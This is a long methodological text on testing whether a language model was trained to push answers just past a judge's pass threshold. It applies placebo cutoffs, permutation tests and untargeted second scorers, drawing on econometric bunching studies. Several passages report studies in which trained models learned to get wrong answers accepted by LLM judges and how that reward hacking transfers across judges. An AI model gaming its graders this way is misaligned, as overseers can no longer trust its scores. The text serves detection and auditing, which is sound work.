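*A Permutation Test for the Regression Kink Design* (Ganong and Jäger, 2017, published in 2018) describes four sources of placebo locations for a similar problem in unemployment insurance. Benefits usually rise with past wages up to a cap, and researchers look for a bend at the cap in how long people stay out of work. In Austria the cap follows past wage growth, so its past changes indicate where it could have been. Without such a record, researchers can use the range of caps that lawmakers debated, or a range around the cap where people on both sides look alike. As a last resort, they can use the whole range of the data. A developer's design notes may similarly list thresholds the team considered and rejected. As placebo cutoffs, these would rank below thresholds from other runs but above values chosen only because they are as round as the target.

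### Judges that grade in whole numbers

When a judge grades from 1 to 10, as many do, these rules leave very few placebo cutoffs to choose from. If the reward starts at 7, there are no bins between 6 and 7 to fit a curve through. Cattaneo and Titiunik advise against methods that rely on smooth curves when a score has only a few distinct values, unless the researcher has reason to believe the particular curve is right. They suggest comparing the last value below the cutoff with the value at the cutoff, which doesn't require a curve.

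A threshold-pressure test measures how much the ratio of 7s to 6s changed during training, using other pairs of neighbouring grades as placebos. In an invented example, a model receives 1,500 sixes and 1,800 sevens before the threshold reward, and 1,000 sixes and 2,400 sevens after it. The ratio doubles, from 1.2 to 2.4. Over the same period, the ratio of 9s to 8s rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the ratio of 5s to 4s from 2.0 to 2.4. Both placebo ratios grew by a factor of 1.2, so the effect at the target, relative to the placebos, is 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

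The formula for the ideal policy supports this comparison. If the reward equals the grade, training multiplies the ratio between every pair of neighbouring grades by the same factor, e^(1/β), so dividing by the ratio for a placebo pair cancels it exactly. If the reward only steps at 7, the ratio of 7s to 6s is the only one between neighbouring grades that changes. This holds for answers to a single prompt. Over a mixture of prompts, the factors will differ somewhat between pairs, and the analyst can see by how much from the spread among the placebo pairs.

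A scale from 1 to 10 has only six such pairs. There are nine pairs of neighbouring grades, but one is the target, 6–7, and two others, 5–6 and 7–8, share a grade with it. If the analyst has the probability that the judge gives to each grade, the weighted average of the grades is a finer score with room for more placebos. However, the developer rewarded the whole-number grade, and answers with the same average may receive a 6 or a 7. This blurs the step on the finer scale, so a test for a sharp jump may miss it.

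### Using many placebos as a reference distribution

With one or two placebos, the analyst can subtract their change from the target's, but learns little about how much such changes vary when nothing happened. A larger set provides that information. Ganong and Jäger propose treating the location of the threshold as random, as if someone had drawn it from a set of possible locations. If the threshold had no effect, the real location is one draw among many, and its estimate is equally likely to take any rank. For a threshold-pressure test the natural quantity to rank is the change in excess mass between the earlier and the later checkpoint. With K placebos, the p-value is

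$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of placebos whose change is at least as large as the target's}}{K+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself, so p cannot be smaller than 1/(K+1), even if the target has the largest change. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 placebos. Ganong and Jäger use a two-sided version, which doubles the smaller one-tailed p-value and would need at least 39. A threshold reward should only raise the excess on the favoured side, so a one-sided test is defensible if the analyst commits to it before seeing the results.

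A p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen placebo cutoffs, which is a lot. A scale from 0 to 1 has only eight other values as round as 0.70, and the smallest p-value they allow is 1/9, or 0.11. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) has the same problem with a small pool of comparison units, and adds placebos in time, which are earlier dates treated as if the regulation had begun then. The equivalent for a model is the change in excess at 0.70 between two checkpoints from before the threshold reward was introduced. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, though, so ten of them provide less information than ten separate runs.

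Placing placebos closer together doesn't solve the problem either, because their windows overlap. Windows that are 0.03 wide and start at 0.60 and 0.61 share two of their three bins, so a lump in the scores in those bins raises both estimates. Imagine 100 candidate locations in 20 groups of five, with nearly the same estimate for every location within a group. The analyst discards the target's four neighbours, because real pressure would have affected them too, and ranks the target against the other 95. Without any threshold pressure, the target still has a 5% chance of being in the group with the highest estimates. It then ranks first and gets a p-value of 1/96, or about 1%, for a result that occurs 5% of the time. An analyst should therefore count only windows that don't overlap.

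The assumption of random placement also fails, Ganong and Jäger warn, if policymakers chose the location because of the shape of the data. A developer does the same by looking at a histogram and setting the threshold so that 5% of answers lie beyond it. The p-value is then no longer exact, but the spread of the placebo estimates is still a useful rough guide.

Where placement is close to random, the placebo test protects against treating gentle curvature as a bend, which can be a serious error. Ganong and Jäger simulated data modelled on Austrian and Swedish unemployment records, with no real bend at the cap. A standard linear method gave a significant result 38% of the time on the Austrian data and 37% on the Swedish, instead of the intended 5%. The placebo test's rate was 5%. A large sample doesn't remove this problem. In the 2014 version of their work, Ganong and Jäger applied the linear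 method to the relation between age and earnings for 4.4 million people in the 1980 United States census. No policy changes at age 27, yet the conventional p-value there was far lower than the placebo p-value.

Comparing the real cutoff with placebo cutoffs reduces the test's power. When Ganong and Jäger added a real bend to the simulated Austrian data, the placebo test missed it 73% of the time, although it never missed the bend in the Swedish data. The Austrian placebo estimates tended to have the same sign as the real estimate, so the real estimate did not stand out. A test on a strongly curved score distribution could fail in the same way, and a high p-value would then be only weak evidence against optimisation pressure.

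### What smoothness elsewhere can show

Placebo cutoffs provide only indirect evidence about the target. Cattaneo and colleagues caution that continuity away from the cutoff is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for continuity at the cutoff. A judge might grade smoothly around 0.60 and 0.80 but return 0.70 too often, perhaps because 70% is a common pass mark in its training text. The placebos would then show no excess, even though the excess at 0.70 was an artefact. Or a judge might return 0.60 too often but not 0.70, and the excess at that placebo would cast doubt on a sound result. Adding placebos doesn't help in either case. Only scores around 0.70 from a model that was never optimised against the threshold can show how the judge behaves there, which is why the double difference also needs the earlier checkpoint.

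The worked example in Cattaneo and colleagues' textbook still leaves room for interpretation. It compares women's education in Turkish towns where an Islamic party narrowly won or lost the 1994 mayoral election. At the real cutoff, a winning margin of zero, the estimated effect is 3.0 percentage points (p = 0.076). At six artificial cutoffs between −3 and 3 points, no p-value is below 0.4, and Cattaneo and colleagues conclude that the outcome does not jump there. But the estimate at the artificial cutoff of 3 is 3.8, larger than the real one. A rank test on the seven estimates would rank the real cutoff second, giving a p-value of 2/7, or 0.29.

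This is partly because the estimate at 3 uses only 124 towns, compared with 795 at the real cutoff, which makes it much noisier. Dividing each estimate by its standard error before ranking reduces this problem. An analyst should also do this when ranking the window at 0.80, which has 37 answers, alongside the one at 0.60.

### Colombia's moving thresholds

*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), a working paper on Colombian public purchases between 2015 and 2026, shows what good placebos look like and how they can still go wrong. Colombian law lets public bodies use faster and less competitive procedures when the estimated value of a purchase does not exceed a threshold. The threshold for an open tender is 280, 450, 650, 850 or 1,000 monthly minimum wages, depending on which of five bands the buyer's annual budget falls into. The threshold for small purchases,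 which have the simplest procedure, is a tenth of that amount.

The government resets the minimum wage every January, which changes the peso value of every threshold by 3.5% to 23% a year. For buyers in the lowest band, the small-purchase threshold rose from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025. Rounding could also cause bunching, since 28% of the estimated values in the sample are exact multiples of a million pesos. Bunching caused by rounding would stay at the same peso values from year to year, whereas bunching caused by the threshold would move every January.

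Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found 49,631 more purchases in the last five percent below the small-purchase threshold than a fitted polynomial predicts (a surplus of about 620%), and 3,157 more below the tender threshold (about 170%). Their bunching measure, the surplus divided by the expected count in one bin, was 30.8 and 8.4 at the true thresholds. When they used the previous and following years' thresholds as placebo cutoffs, the measure was between −1.3 and −0.6.

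They also estimated bunching for the buyers in each band at the thresholds of all five bands. At buyers' own thresholds, the measure averaged 32.4 for small purchases and 7.6 for tenders, compared with −0.9 and −0.4 at the other bands' thresholds. If buyers had bunched at these amounts because the numbers themselves were attractive, buyers in the other bands should have bunched there too.

A developer could build the same matrix by training several copies of one model, each with a different threshold, and measuring every copy's excess at every cutoff. Assigning the thresholds to the copies at random allows a stronger rank test than a row of placebos in one run. The analyst adds up each copy's excess at its own threshold (the diagonal) and compares this total with the total for every other way of matching copies to thresholds. Each total includes every copy once and every cutoff once, so a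 judge's tendency to give scores of 0.70 adds the same amount to all of them. The smallest possible p-value is 0.042 with four copies (24 matchings) and 0.008 with five (120 matchings).

The placebo estimates in the Colombian data are slightly negative. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño note that a buyer's real spike can fall among the bins used to fit the curve at another band's threshold, which raises the expected count and makes the surplus look too small. The same thing probably happened at the wrong-year thresholds. With five bins in the window, an estimate of −1.3 is an excess mass of −26%. This is small next to a surplus of 620%, but it would hide an effect of 8 points like the one in the earlier example.

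To avoid relying on a polynomial, they also used buyers in higher bands as the control, at the same peso values and in the same year. They could not use lower bands because the hole above a buyer's own threshold extends to about 1.5 times the threshold, so a lower band's hole would fall inside the range where they compared the two densities. Higher bands have both their spike and their hole further up. This limited the method to the two lowest bands, where it gave a surplus of 41,165 small purchases, compared with 34,223 from the polynomial. Both methods show very large bunching, but the estimate based on higher bands is about a fifth larger.

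The placebos make rounding an unlikely explanation, but the size of the surplus is still uncertain. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño resampled whole band-years instead of individual buyers, to allow for shocks that a band's buyers share in a given year, the standard error rose from 2,076 to 10,052 for small purchases and from 182 to 624 for tenders. Even with these larger standard errors, both surpluses were about five standard errors from zero.

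The study also includes a retired threshold: a value limit for public tenders in Chile that a 2024 reform abolished. While the limit existed, there was a surplus of 1,017 tenders just below it. In 2025 and 2026 the estimated surplus was −49, with a standard error of 31. Bunching was no longer visible at the old limit, as with the lapsed insurance cap in China.

### When a threshold contaminates its own placebo

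In Colombia, consulting contracts above the small-purchase threshold go through a merit contest whatever their value, so buyers gain nothing by keeping them below the tender threshold. The surplus at the tender threshold was −15 contracts, with a standard error of 17. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call this a strict zero, but the standard error corresponds to about 8 points of excess mass, so a modest surplus remains possible. The result is also specific to the tender threshold. Consulting contracts bunch heavily at the small-purchase threshold, which does affect them, with a surplus of 2,377.

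Other procedures without a value limit did show bunching. Reverse auctions and merit contests combined, direct contracting, and purchases by bodies with their own procurement rules had surpluses of roughly 8% to 24% of the expected count. Nearly all of the surplus was at exactly the threshold value, with no shortfall above it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain that the threshold had become a focal number, which people use when drawing up budgets even where it has no legal force, and that bodies with their own rules often copy the statutory limits into their manuals. They conclude that focal numbers account for at most about a tenth of the main estimates.

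A public threshold can therefore contaminate the placebo. The control group had no reason to stay below the threshold, but they knew the number and used it. In Colombia this made little difference because the real effect was large. In a language model, the effect might be only a few points, so contamination of 8% to 24% could hide it.

The same thing could happen with language models in at least two ways. If the judge's instructions give 0.70 as the pass mark, its grades may cluster there for every model it scores, including models that were never optimised against that threshold. This cancels in the double difference if the instructions were the same at both checkpoints, but not if the developer added the pass mark when it introduced the reward. Other teams may also use a published pass mark to filter their own training data. Their models would then have been optimised against 0.70 too,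 and an analyst who used them as controls would subtract part of the effect and underestimate it.

The shape of the surplus can help distinguish a focal number from threshold pressure. A focal number produces a spike at exactly 0.70, whereas threshold pressure should also raise the counts in the bins up to 0.73 and leave fewer answers than expected just below 0.70. Recomputing the surplus without the answers graded exactly 0.70 removes most of the focal number's contribution, but also some of the effect of threshold pressure. In Colombia, leaving out purchases exactly at the small-purchase threshold reduced the surplus from 49,631 to 37,070.

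A developer who expects to run this test can prevent much of the contamination by keeping the threshold out of the judge's instructions and out of public documents. Drawing the threshold at random from a range of acceptable values is better still, because the assumption of random placement then holds by design. A random draw can also produce a value such as 0.68, which is less likely to be a focal number than 0.70.

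## Choosing untargeted scorers and checking them for leaked pressure

A placebo cutoff can miss artefacts that come from the answers themselves. An untargeted scorer, such as a second judge that had no influence on training, can catch some of them. If training makes hundreds of answers nearly identical and the training judge happens to give them 0.71, a placebo cutoff at 0.60 won't reveal this artefact, but a second judge's scores for those answers may well cluster too.

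The main weakness of this control is leakage, because the second judge may also score highly whatever the model learned to do to reach 0.70. Choosing a scorer mostly involves keeping leakage small and estimating what remains.

### What "withheld" means

A scorer is untargeted only if the developer withheld it from training. For this test the word has a strict meaning. A withheld scorer took no part in:

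- the reward
- the filtering of training data
- the choice of checkpoint
- the decision to stop training
- the training of the reward model

Checkpoint selection is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any weights. Suppose a team saves twenty equally good checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest pass rate on a second judge. If chance alone makes the pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's rate will be about 1.9 points above the average. Some of the extra passes will fall just above the cutoff, so the excess at the control rises and the double difference comes out too low. Stopping a run when the second judge's scores peak has the same effect.

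The last item on the list rules out some scorers that look independent. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, two large "gold" reward models served as the measure of true quality, and smaller reward models supplied the training reward. But the gold models had also chosen the better answer in each of the 111,515 pairs used to train the smaller models, so the training reward was an imitation of the gold reward. The gold models can still measure quality, but they were not strictly withheld from training.

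A scorer's instructions, its rubric and the code that reads off the grade also affect the score, as well as the model itself. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a dialogue agent to care for simulated dementia patients, using a Qwen model as the judge. They later had a DeepSeek model re-grade the finished agent's dialogues with identical instructions. The DeepSeek model wasn't used in training, but the rubric was, so an agent that had learned to satisfy particular rubric items would score well with either judge.

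Outsiders can rarely check a developer's records for all of this. They can instead use a judge model released after the developer froze the checkpoint, since it cannot have influenced the run. The new judge may still resemble the training judge, though, so their errors may not be independent.

### Sharing the artefacts but not the pressure

These two requirements conflict, as they do for placebo cutoffs. A scorer closely related to the training judge is likely to share both the judge's artefacts and its optimisation pressure, while a completely unrelated scorer is likely to share neither.

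A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows what each choice costs. Let P be the effect of threshold pressure at the target and ΔA the change in the target's artefact during training, both in points of excess mass. Suppose that a share κ of the artefact's change also appears at the control, and that a share λ of the pressure leaks into it. Ignoring noise, the double difference is

$$D = (1-\lambda)\,P + (1-\kappa)\,\Delta A$$

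D equals P if λ is 0 and κ is 1. The table uses invented values for three kinds of control and assumes an artefact that grew by 4 points.

| Control | κ | λ | D if P is 8 | D if P is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge with reworded instructions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge from another developer, same scale | 0.7 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Word count | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

Using the reworded judge as the control hides more than half of the real pressure. Using the word count hides none, but the whole artefact is counted as pressure, which gives an estimate of 4 points in a run that had no threshold. The judge in the middle row gives nearly the right answer, partly by luck, because its two errors have opposite signs.

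An analyst should worry more about artefacts when trying to accuse a developer of training against a threshold, and more about leakage when trying to clear a model.

### Placing the cutoff on another scale

The second scorer also needs a cutoff. The analyst can use the same number, 0.70, or the score with the same percentile rank among the starting checkpoint's answers.

These can be far apart. In the earlier example, the training judge's grades followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.70 was higher than 93% of them. Suppose a more generous judge gives the same answers a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.08. For this judge, 0.70 is at the 84th percentile, and the 93rd percentile is 0.74. Out of ten thousand answers, this judge would grade about 740 between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 310 for the training judge.

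Using the same number for both judges makes sense if the number itself causes the artefact. Two judges that both round to tenths, or that both treat 70% as a pass mark, will have surpluses at 0.70 whatever share of answers lies above it. This assumes that both judges use the scale in the same way. A scorer with a different range, such as a reward model whose scores run from −5 to 5, has no equivalent of 0.70.

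Percentile matching suits artefacts that belong to the answers, such as a cluster of near-copies, but it assumes that both scorers rank the cluster about the same. If the training judge places it at the 94th percentile and the second judge at the 80th, the cluster falls outside the control's window and its effect doesn't cancel. Percentile matching also doesn't control for rounding, because the matched cutoff, 0.74, is not a round number. The analyst should match the top of the window in the same way as the bottom, which here gives a window from 0.74 to about 0.76, and then keep both values fixed. If the analyst recalculates the percentile after training, the same share of answers will always lie above the control's cutoff, so a general rise in scores will disappear from the control but not from the target.

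A third way to match cutoffs works when the problems have known answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics against a range of judges and compared how easily each judge was fooled. For each pairing of model and judge, it set the cutoff so that the judge accepted 80% of the starting model's correct answers. The judges still differed in the share of the starting model's wrong answers they accepted, from 16% to 56%, and any other rule for matching cutoffs would also leave scorers unequal in some respects.

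Computing D twice, once with the same number and once with the same percentile, takes little work. If D is much smaller with the same number, rounding at 0.70 is a likely reason, since only the same-number control subtracts the effect of rounding.

### How much pressure leaks through a correlation

People often judge whether two scorers are independent by their correlation. A simple model shows why this is a poor guide to leakage.

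Put both scorers on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Both cutoffs are at 1.0, and both windows run from 1.0 to 1.25. Training lifts some answers from 0.875 to 1.0 on the training scorer. Assume that the second scorer treats a lifted answer like any other answer with its new score. For answers with a training score of s, the second score then has mean rs and standard deviation √(1−r²). The leakage is the share of lifted answers in the second scorer's window after the lift, minus the share that was there before:

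$$\lambda = P(1 \le S_2 < 1.25 \mid S_1 = 1) - P(1 \le S_2 < 1.25 \mid S_1 = 0.875)$$

| Correlation r | In the second window before | In the second window after | Leakage λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 16.9% | 19.8% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 16.8% | 43.9% | 27% |

All the lifted answers enter the target's window. If the expected counts in the two windows are equal, a true effect of 8 points gives a D of about 7.8 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.8 at 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call very high, puts D only a quarter of a point below the true effect.

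The leakage is small because the second scorer's scores are widely scattered. At r = 0.9, a lifted answer's second score rises by 0.11 on average, while the second scores of such answers have a standard deviation of 0.44. The second window is 0.25 wide, so the answers that enter it from below barely outnumber those that leave at the top. The leaked answers also spread over a broad range of scores, and the curve fitted around the control's cutoff will absorb some of them.

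However, the correlation predicts the leak reliably only if lifted answers resemble ordinary ones, and training can make them differ. If the model has learned a quirk that only the training scorer rewards, the second score doesn't rise and nothing leaks. If it has learned something that both scorers reward, much more can leak than the correlation suggests.

In an extreme case with a thousand answers, the two scores are unrelated for 900 of them. The other 100 lack a list of sources, and both scorers give each of them 0.9, which a list would raise to 1.0. The correlation over all thousand answers is only about 0.07. But if training teaches the model to add the list, all 100 answers enter both windows, so the leakage is 100% and D is zero.

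So the overall correlation between two scorers matters less than whether the same change moves an answer past both thresholds. The risk is greatest when the scorers share a rubric item or a preference for some format, because a single change then raises both scores. The rubric of Song and colleagues shows how this could happen. One of its scales has a maximum of 8 points, 3 of them for progress towards a care task, such as getting the patient to take a pill. A dialogue that meets every other item on the scale scores 5 without this one and 8 with it. If the developers had rewarded only dialogues with at least 6 points, which they did not, an agent that learned to meet this item would have moved such dialogues past the threshold with any judge that applied the rubric competently.

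### Reward models with common origins

The studies described below measured whether scorers make the same errors, which indicates where leakage is likely but not how much of it would fall just past a cutoff. None of them measured a pile-up on a withheld scorer's scale.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each, again varying only the seed, making 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points.

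The differences appeared once a reward model was used to choose among answers. Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers and had the others re-score its choice. Reward models built from the same pretrained copy as the one that made the choice gave the answer clearly higher scores than those built from other copies, and the gap persisted in the largest models. Two reward models from different copies disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues mention that Gleave and Irving had already suspected in 2022 that a shared pretrained model explained their poor results from combining several reward models.

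A scorer that shares pretraining with the training scorer will therefore tend to leak more. Even reward models with shared pretraining, though, rated the chosen answers lower than the model that had chosen them did. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the reward models' rankings agreed less and less as reinforcement learning went on, especially between models built from different pretrained copies, so a correlation measured before training may overstate the agreement afterwards. Lower agreement should mean less leakage, but it also weakens the control, which may lose some of the artefacts it shared with the training scorer.

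Changing the seed did not remove every shared error. Models trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats, and combining reward models from different pretrained copies did not prevent this kind of error, because they all scored those formats too highly. These scorers disagreed about much else, but they had the same shared format preference as in the extreme case above.

Wang and colleagues' correlations suggest that using a different base model isn't enough to make scorers independent either. Their two gold reward models were versions of the same product, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and their scores correlated at 0.925. The smaller reward models correlated with the gold reward at about 0.71, although they had learned from its labels. In the leakage model, these correlations correspond to about 4% and 1%, which would be negligible if the assumption about ordinary answers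 held.

They also found that a reward model built on the same base as the policy scored the policy's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher, relative to the gold reward, than reward models from other families did. After a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, the difference was 0.13 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.16). On a scale with a standard deviation of 0.10, this would shift grades by about one bin of 0.01. A constant difference causes little trouble for a percentile cutoff set at the starting checkpoint, which already allows for it, but it makes the same numerical cutoff less comparable between a related and an unrelated scorer.

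Two other papers that Wang and colleagues cite point to less visible ways in which models can be related. Christian and co-authors (2026) report that reward models trained on identical preference data inherit different values from their pretraining. Li and co-authors (2026) describe "preference leakage", in which judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. If a developer fine-tuned a model on text written by another company's model, a judge from that company is related to the fine-tuned model even if the judge never graded any of its answers during training.

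### Do answers that fool one judge fool another?

Two studies from 2026 trained models against judges that had no reference solution, then gave the resulting wrong answers to other judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to favour the answers it accepted over those it rejected. The share of all answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% because the format left no room for written reasoning.

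Zhou then had other judges grade the wrong answers from before and after training. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rise in points | Rise as a share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
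| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge as the control, subtracting 24.8 points from 25.5 would have left only 0.7 points. With the Llama judge, 16.7 points would have remained. The two other Qwen judges moved more in percentage points than the judges from other families. But Gemma had accepted three quarters of the wrong answers from the start, and relative to the room it had left, it moved more than either of those two Qwen judges. A lenient judge from another family can therefore be as compromised as one from the same family.

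Pairwise correlations would have given little indication of how often the judges accepted the same wrong answers. Among the trained model's wrong answers, the verdicts of the 4B Qwen judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge correlated at only 0.29 to 0.38, yet all three accepted 581 of these answers (55%). If their verdicts had been independent, with the same acceptance rates, all three would have accepted about 497.

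These figures count every acceptance, however far the score was above the threshold, so they don't show how much of the rise would count as excess mass in a narrow window. Zhou's setting also favours transfer, because the model could hardly become more accurate. Training could therefore raise its acceptance rate mainly by making errors look plausible, and most judges reward plausibility.

Wang found less transfer. He trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against separate Qwen judges with fixed weights. The reward was the judge's smooth score, so the runs had no threshold. He then gave wrong answers that had fooled these judges to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters. His measure of transfer is 0 if the Llama judge accepts these answers no more often than it accepted the starting model's wrong answers, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For answers that had fooled the weakest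 Qwen judge, transfer was 0.05 with the smaller trained model and −0.18 with the larger one. For the two stronger judges, it was between 0.07 and 0.36.

The results are closer than they look. By the same formula, Zhou's Llama judge moved by 0.17, which is within Wang's range for the stronger judges, though Zhou's figure covers all wrong answers and Wang's only those that had fooled the training judge. The larger transfer in Zhou's study comes from the Qwen and Gemma judges, and Wang didn't test transfer to those families. Wang's pattern also suggests that errors that fool only a weak judge depend on something particular to that judge, while errors that fool a strong judge are more widely convincing. If so, leakage would be worst for developers who train against strong judges. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one task, two small models and one outside judge. An AI model also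 carried out the computations under Wang's direction, and he reports checking the figures himself.

A threshold test would need to compare the same outside judge at matched cutoffs near the threshold, which neither study did. They do show that replacing the training judge with another company's can remove most of the leakage or very little of it.

### A high correlation after training

Song and colleagues used a second judge, DeepSeek, to test whether their caregiver agent had learned to score well with a Qwen judge in particular. Both judges graded 2,000 dialogues by the finished agent, ten for each of 200 situations. Their total scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 and differed by 0.05 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues conclude that the agent is unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family.

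That reading is reasonable, but the DeepSeek judge is still not a good control for threshold pressure, because either a quality improvement or complete leakage would produce high agreement after training. If an agent had learned to meet one rubric item to reach a pass mark, both judges would have credited it and the correlation would have been just as high. Song and her co-authors graded only the final checkpoint, so their data don't show whether the judges' scores moved together during training or agreed equally well before it.

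The average difference of 0.05 is more useful here. It is larger than the 0.03 window in the running example, so two judges who differ by that much will often disagree about whether an answer is in the window. The disagreements were concentrated in borderline cases. On a separate yes-or-no safety check, the judges disagreed on 47 of the 2,000 dialogues, mostly about whether the caregiver was firm or coercive. In 28% of the 200 dialogues with the largest differences in total score, they differed over how many uses of "dear" or of simplified phrasing count as condescending. A threshold test depends on agreement near the cutoff, which can be much worse than overall agreement.

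### Measuring agreement near the cutoff

An analyst can estimate leakage before training by scoring the starting model's answers with both scorers. The analyst takes the answers that the training judge scores just below the target cutoff and those it scores just above, and compares how often each group falls in the second scorer's window. Suppose 8% of the answers graded between 0.67 and 0.70 fall in that window, and 11% of those graded between 0.70 and 0.73 do. The estimated leakage is then 3%. This is the same subtraction as in the leakage model, but it uses real scores, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. With about a thousand answers in each group, the standard error is roughly 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 3% from 27% but not from 1%.

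The estimate covers only differences that already exist among the starting model's answers, and training may introduce others. The analyst can partly address this by taking answers from just below the training judge's line and editing them in ways that training might plausibly teach, one change at a time, such as adding a closing summary, turning a paragraph into a list or citing a source. Both scorers grade each edited answer. If adding a summary takes 40% of the answers over the training judge's line and half of those over the second scorer's line as well, the second scorer is unsuitable for a model that has learned to write summaries. The analyst can check which of these habits appear in the trained model's answers and concentrate on the matching edits.

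After training, it helps to check which answers fall in both the target's window and the control's, because leaked pressure puts the same answers in both. If the control's excess rose by 5 points but the additional answers have ordinary scores on the training judge, leakage is unlikely to be the cause. Some overlap is normal for correlated scorers, so the overlap should be compared with that at the earlier checkpoint.

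### A panel graded by kinship

No single scorer is likely to be close enough to share the artefacts and distant enough to avoid the pressure. Using several at different distances makes the trade-off visible. A panel for a Qwen training judge might consist of:

1. the same judge with reworded instructions
2. a larger Qwen model
3. a model from another family with the same rubric
4. a model from another family with a rubric written independently
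5. a scorer that isn't a language model, such as a word count

If there is pressure, D should grow along this list as leakage falls. But it should also grow without pressure, because the more distant scorers share fewer artefacts. In the table of invented controls, D rises from 3.6 to 8.4 to 12 with pressure, and from 0.4 to 1.2 to 4 without it.

A second training run with a smooth reward can separate the two patterns. It has no threshold, so any D it produces comes from artefacts. If the artefacts changed by the same amount in both runs, subtracting its D from the threshold run's D leaves 3.2, 7.2 and 8 points for the three controls. These figures still rise with distance, but only because leakage falls, and they level off at the true effect of 8. If the figures are still rising at the most distant scorer, the largest is best treated as a lower bound on the true effect. Without a second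 run, changes between checkpoints from before the threshold reward was introduced give a rougher estimate of how much of the artefact each scorer shares.

It is better to report the scorers separately than to merge them into a single control, because averaging several leaky scorers produces a leaky control. Zhou proves a similar result for panels of judges. He assumes that each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more plausible, and that the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. If the voting rule never lets an extra acceptance turn a pass into a fail, the panel has the same weakness as its judges, and an answer plausible enough to convince all of them will pass. In his experiment, the strictest rule required all three families to accept an answer, and it still passed 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

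Using more judges in the reward doesn't stop pressure from leaking to untargeted scorers either. When Zhou trained directly against the strict three-judge panel, the scores of a judge outside the panel moved more than before. If a developer trains against a varied panel, an analyst may have few suitable scorers left that the training hasn't affected.

### Exact checkers and human graders

Scorers may share a bias towards plausible answers, and the safest protection is to use one that works differently. Zhou compared each final answer with a stored solution, so an answer couldn't pass by being convincing. No judge saw the solution, and no training step used it.

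An exact checker usually returns only right or wrong, so its output has no scale on which to place a cutoff or count excess mass in a window. It can still be used to count how many of the surplus answers in the target's window are correct. Suppose that window should hold 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, but the analyst observes 1,180, with 620 correct. Only 20 of the 180 surplus answers are correct, which suggests that training mostly helped wrong answers pass. This doesn't show whether the threshold was the cause, because a smooth reward could also have made wrong answers more convincing. Even if all 180 had been correct, the threshold might still have caused the surplus by rewarding the model for improving just enough to pass.

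Checkers also produce artefacts. Wang used a program that looked for a number after a marker and otherwise took the last number in the text. Of 300 checked answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, 17 were correct. In each of the 17, the model had written its answer in a sentence and another number followed, as in a solution that ends with a quantity "in 2 hours". Twelve of them came from one combination of model and judge. An earlier version of the program required the marker, and it began to mark correct answers wrong when some models stopped writing the marker during training. Such a change can look like a loss of accuracy between two checkpoints, so the analyst should read a sample of answers from both.

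A language-model judge can also behave more like a checker if it has to solve the problem first. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. How a judge reaches its grade can therefore matter more than which company built it. A solve-first judge is a promising untargeted scorer for problems with a definite answer, though it is unlikely to round scores the way a judge that grades by impression does.

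Essays and conversations have no stored solution to check against, so the usual alternative is human graders. They were not part of the reward unless the developer trained the reward model on their preferences. If so, the strict definition excludes those graders, and others given the same instructions are doubtful. The main limitation of human graders is their imprecision. Song and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 400 pairs of caregiver dialogues, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The raters agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language-model judge matched the majority's verdict 81% of the time, and most of its mismatches were on pairs that people considered a tie.

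Human graders who can't agree which of two similar dialogues is better will not reliably tell an answer worth 0.69 from one worth 0.71. Their grades spread both artefacts and leaked pressure over a wide range, so a control based on them will show little excess from either source. Its absence is therefore not evidence that the surplus at the target came from the threshold. Like an exact checker, human graders are more useful for examining the surplus answers. An analyst can mix answers from just above and just below the target cutoff, hide the scores, and check whether graders rate the higher-scoring group as better.

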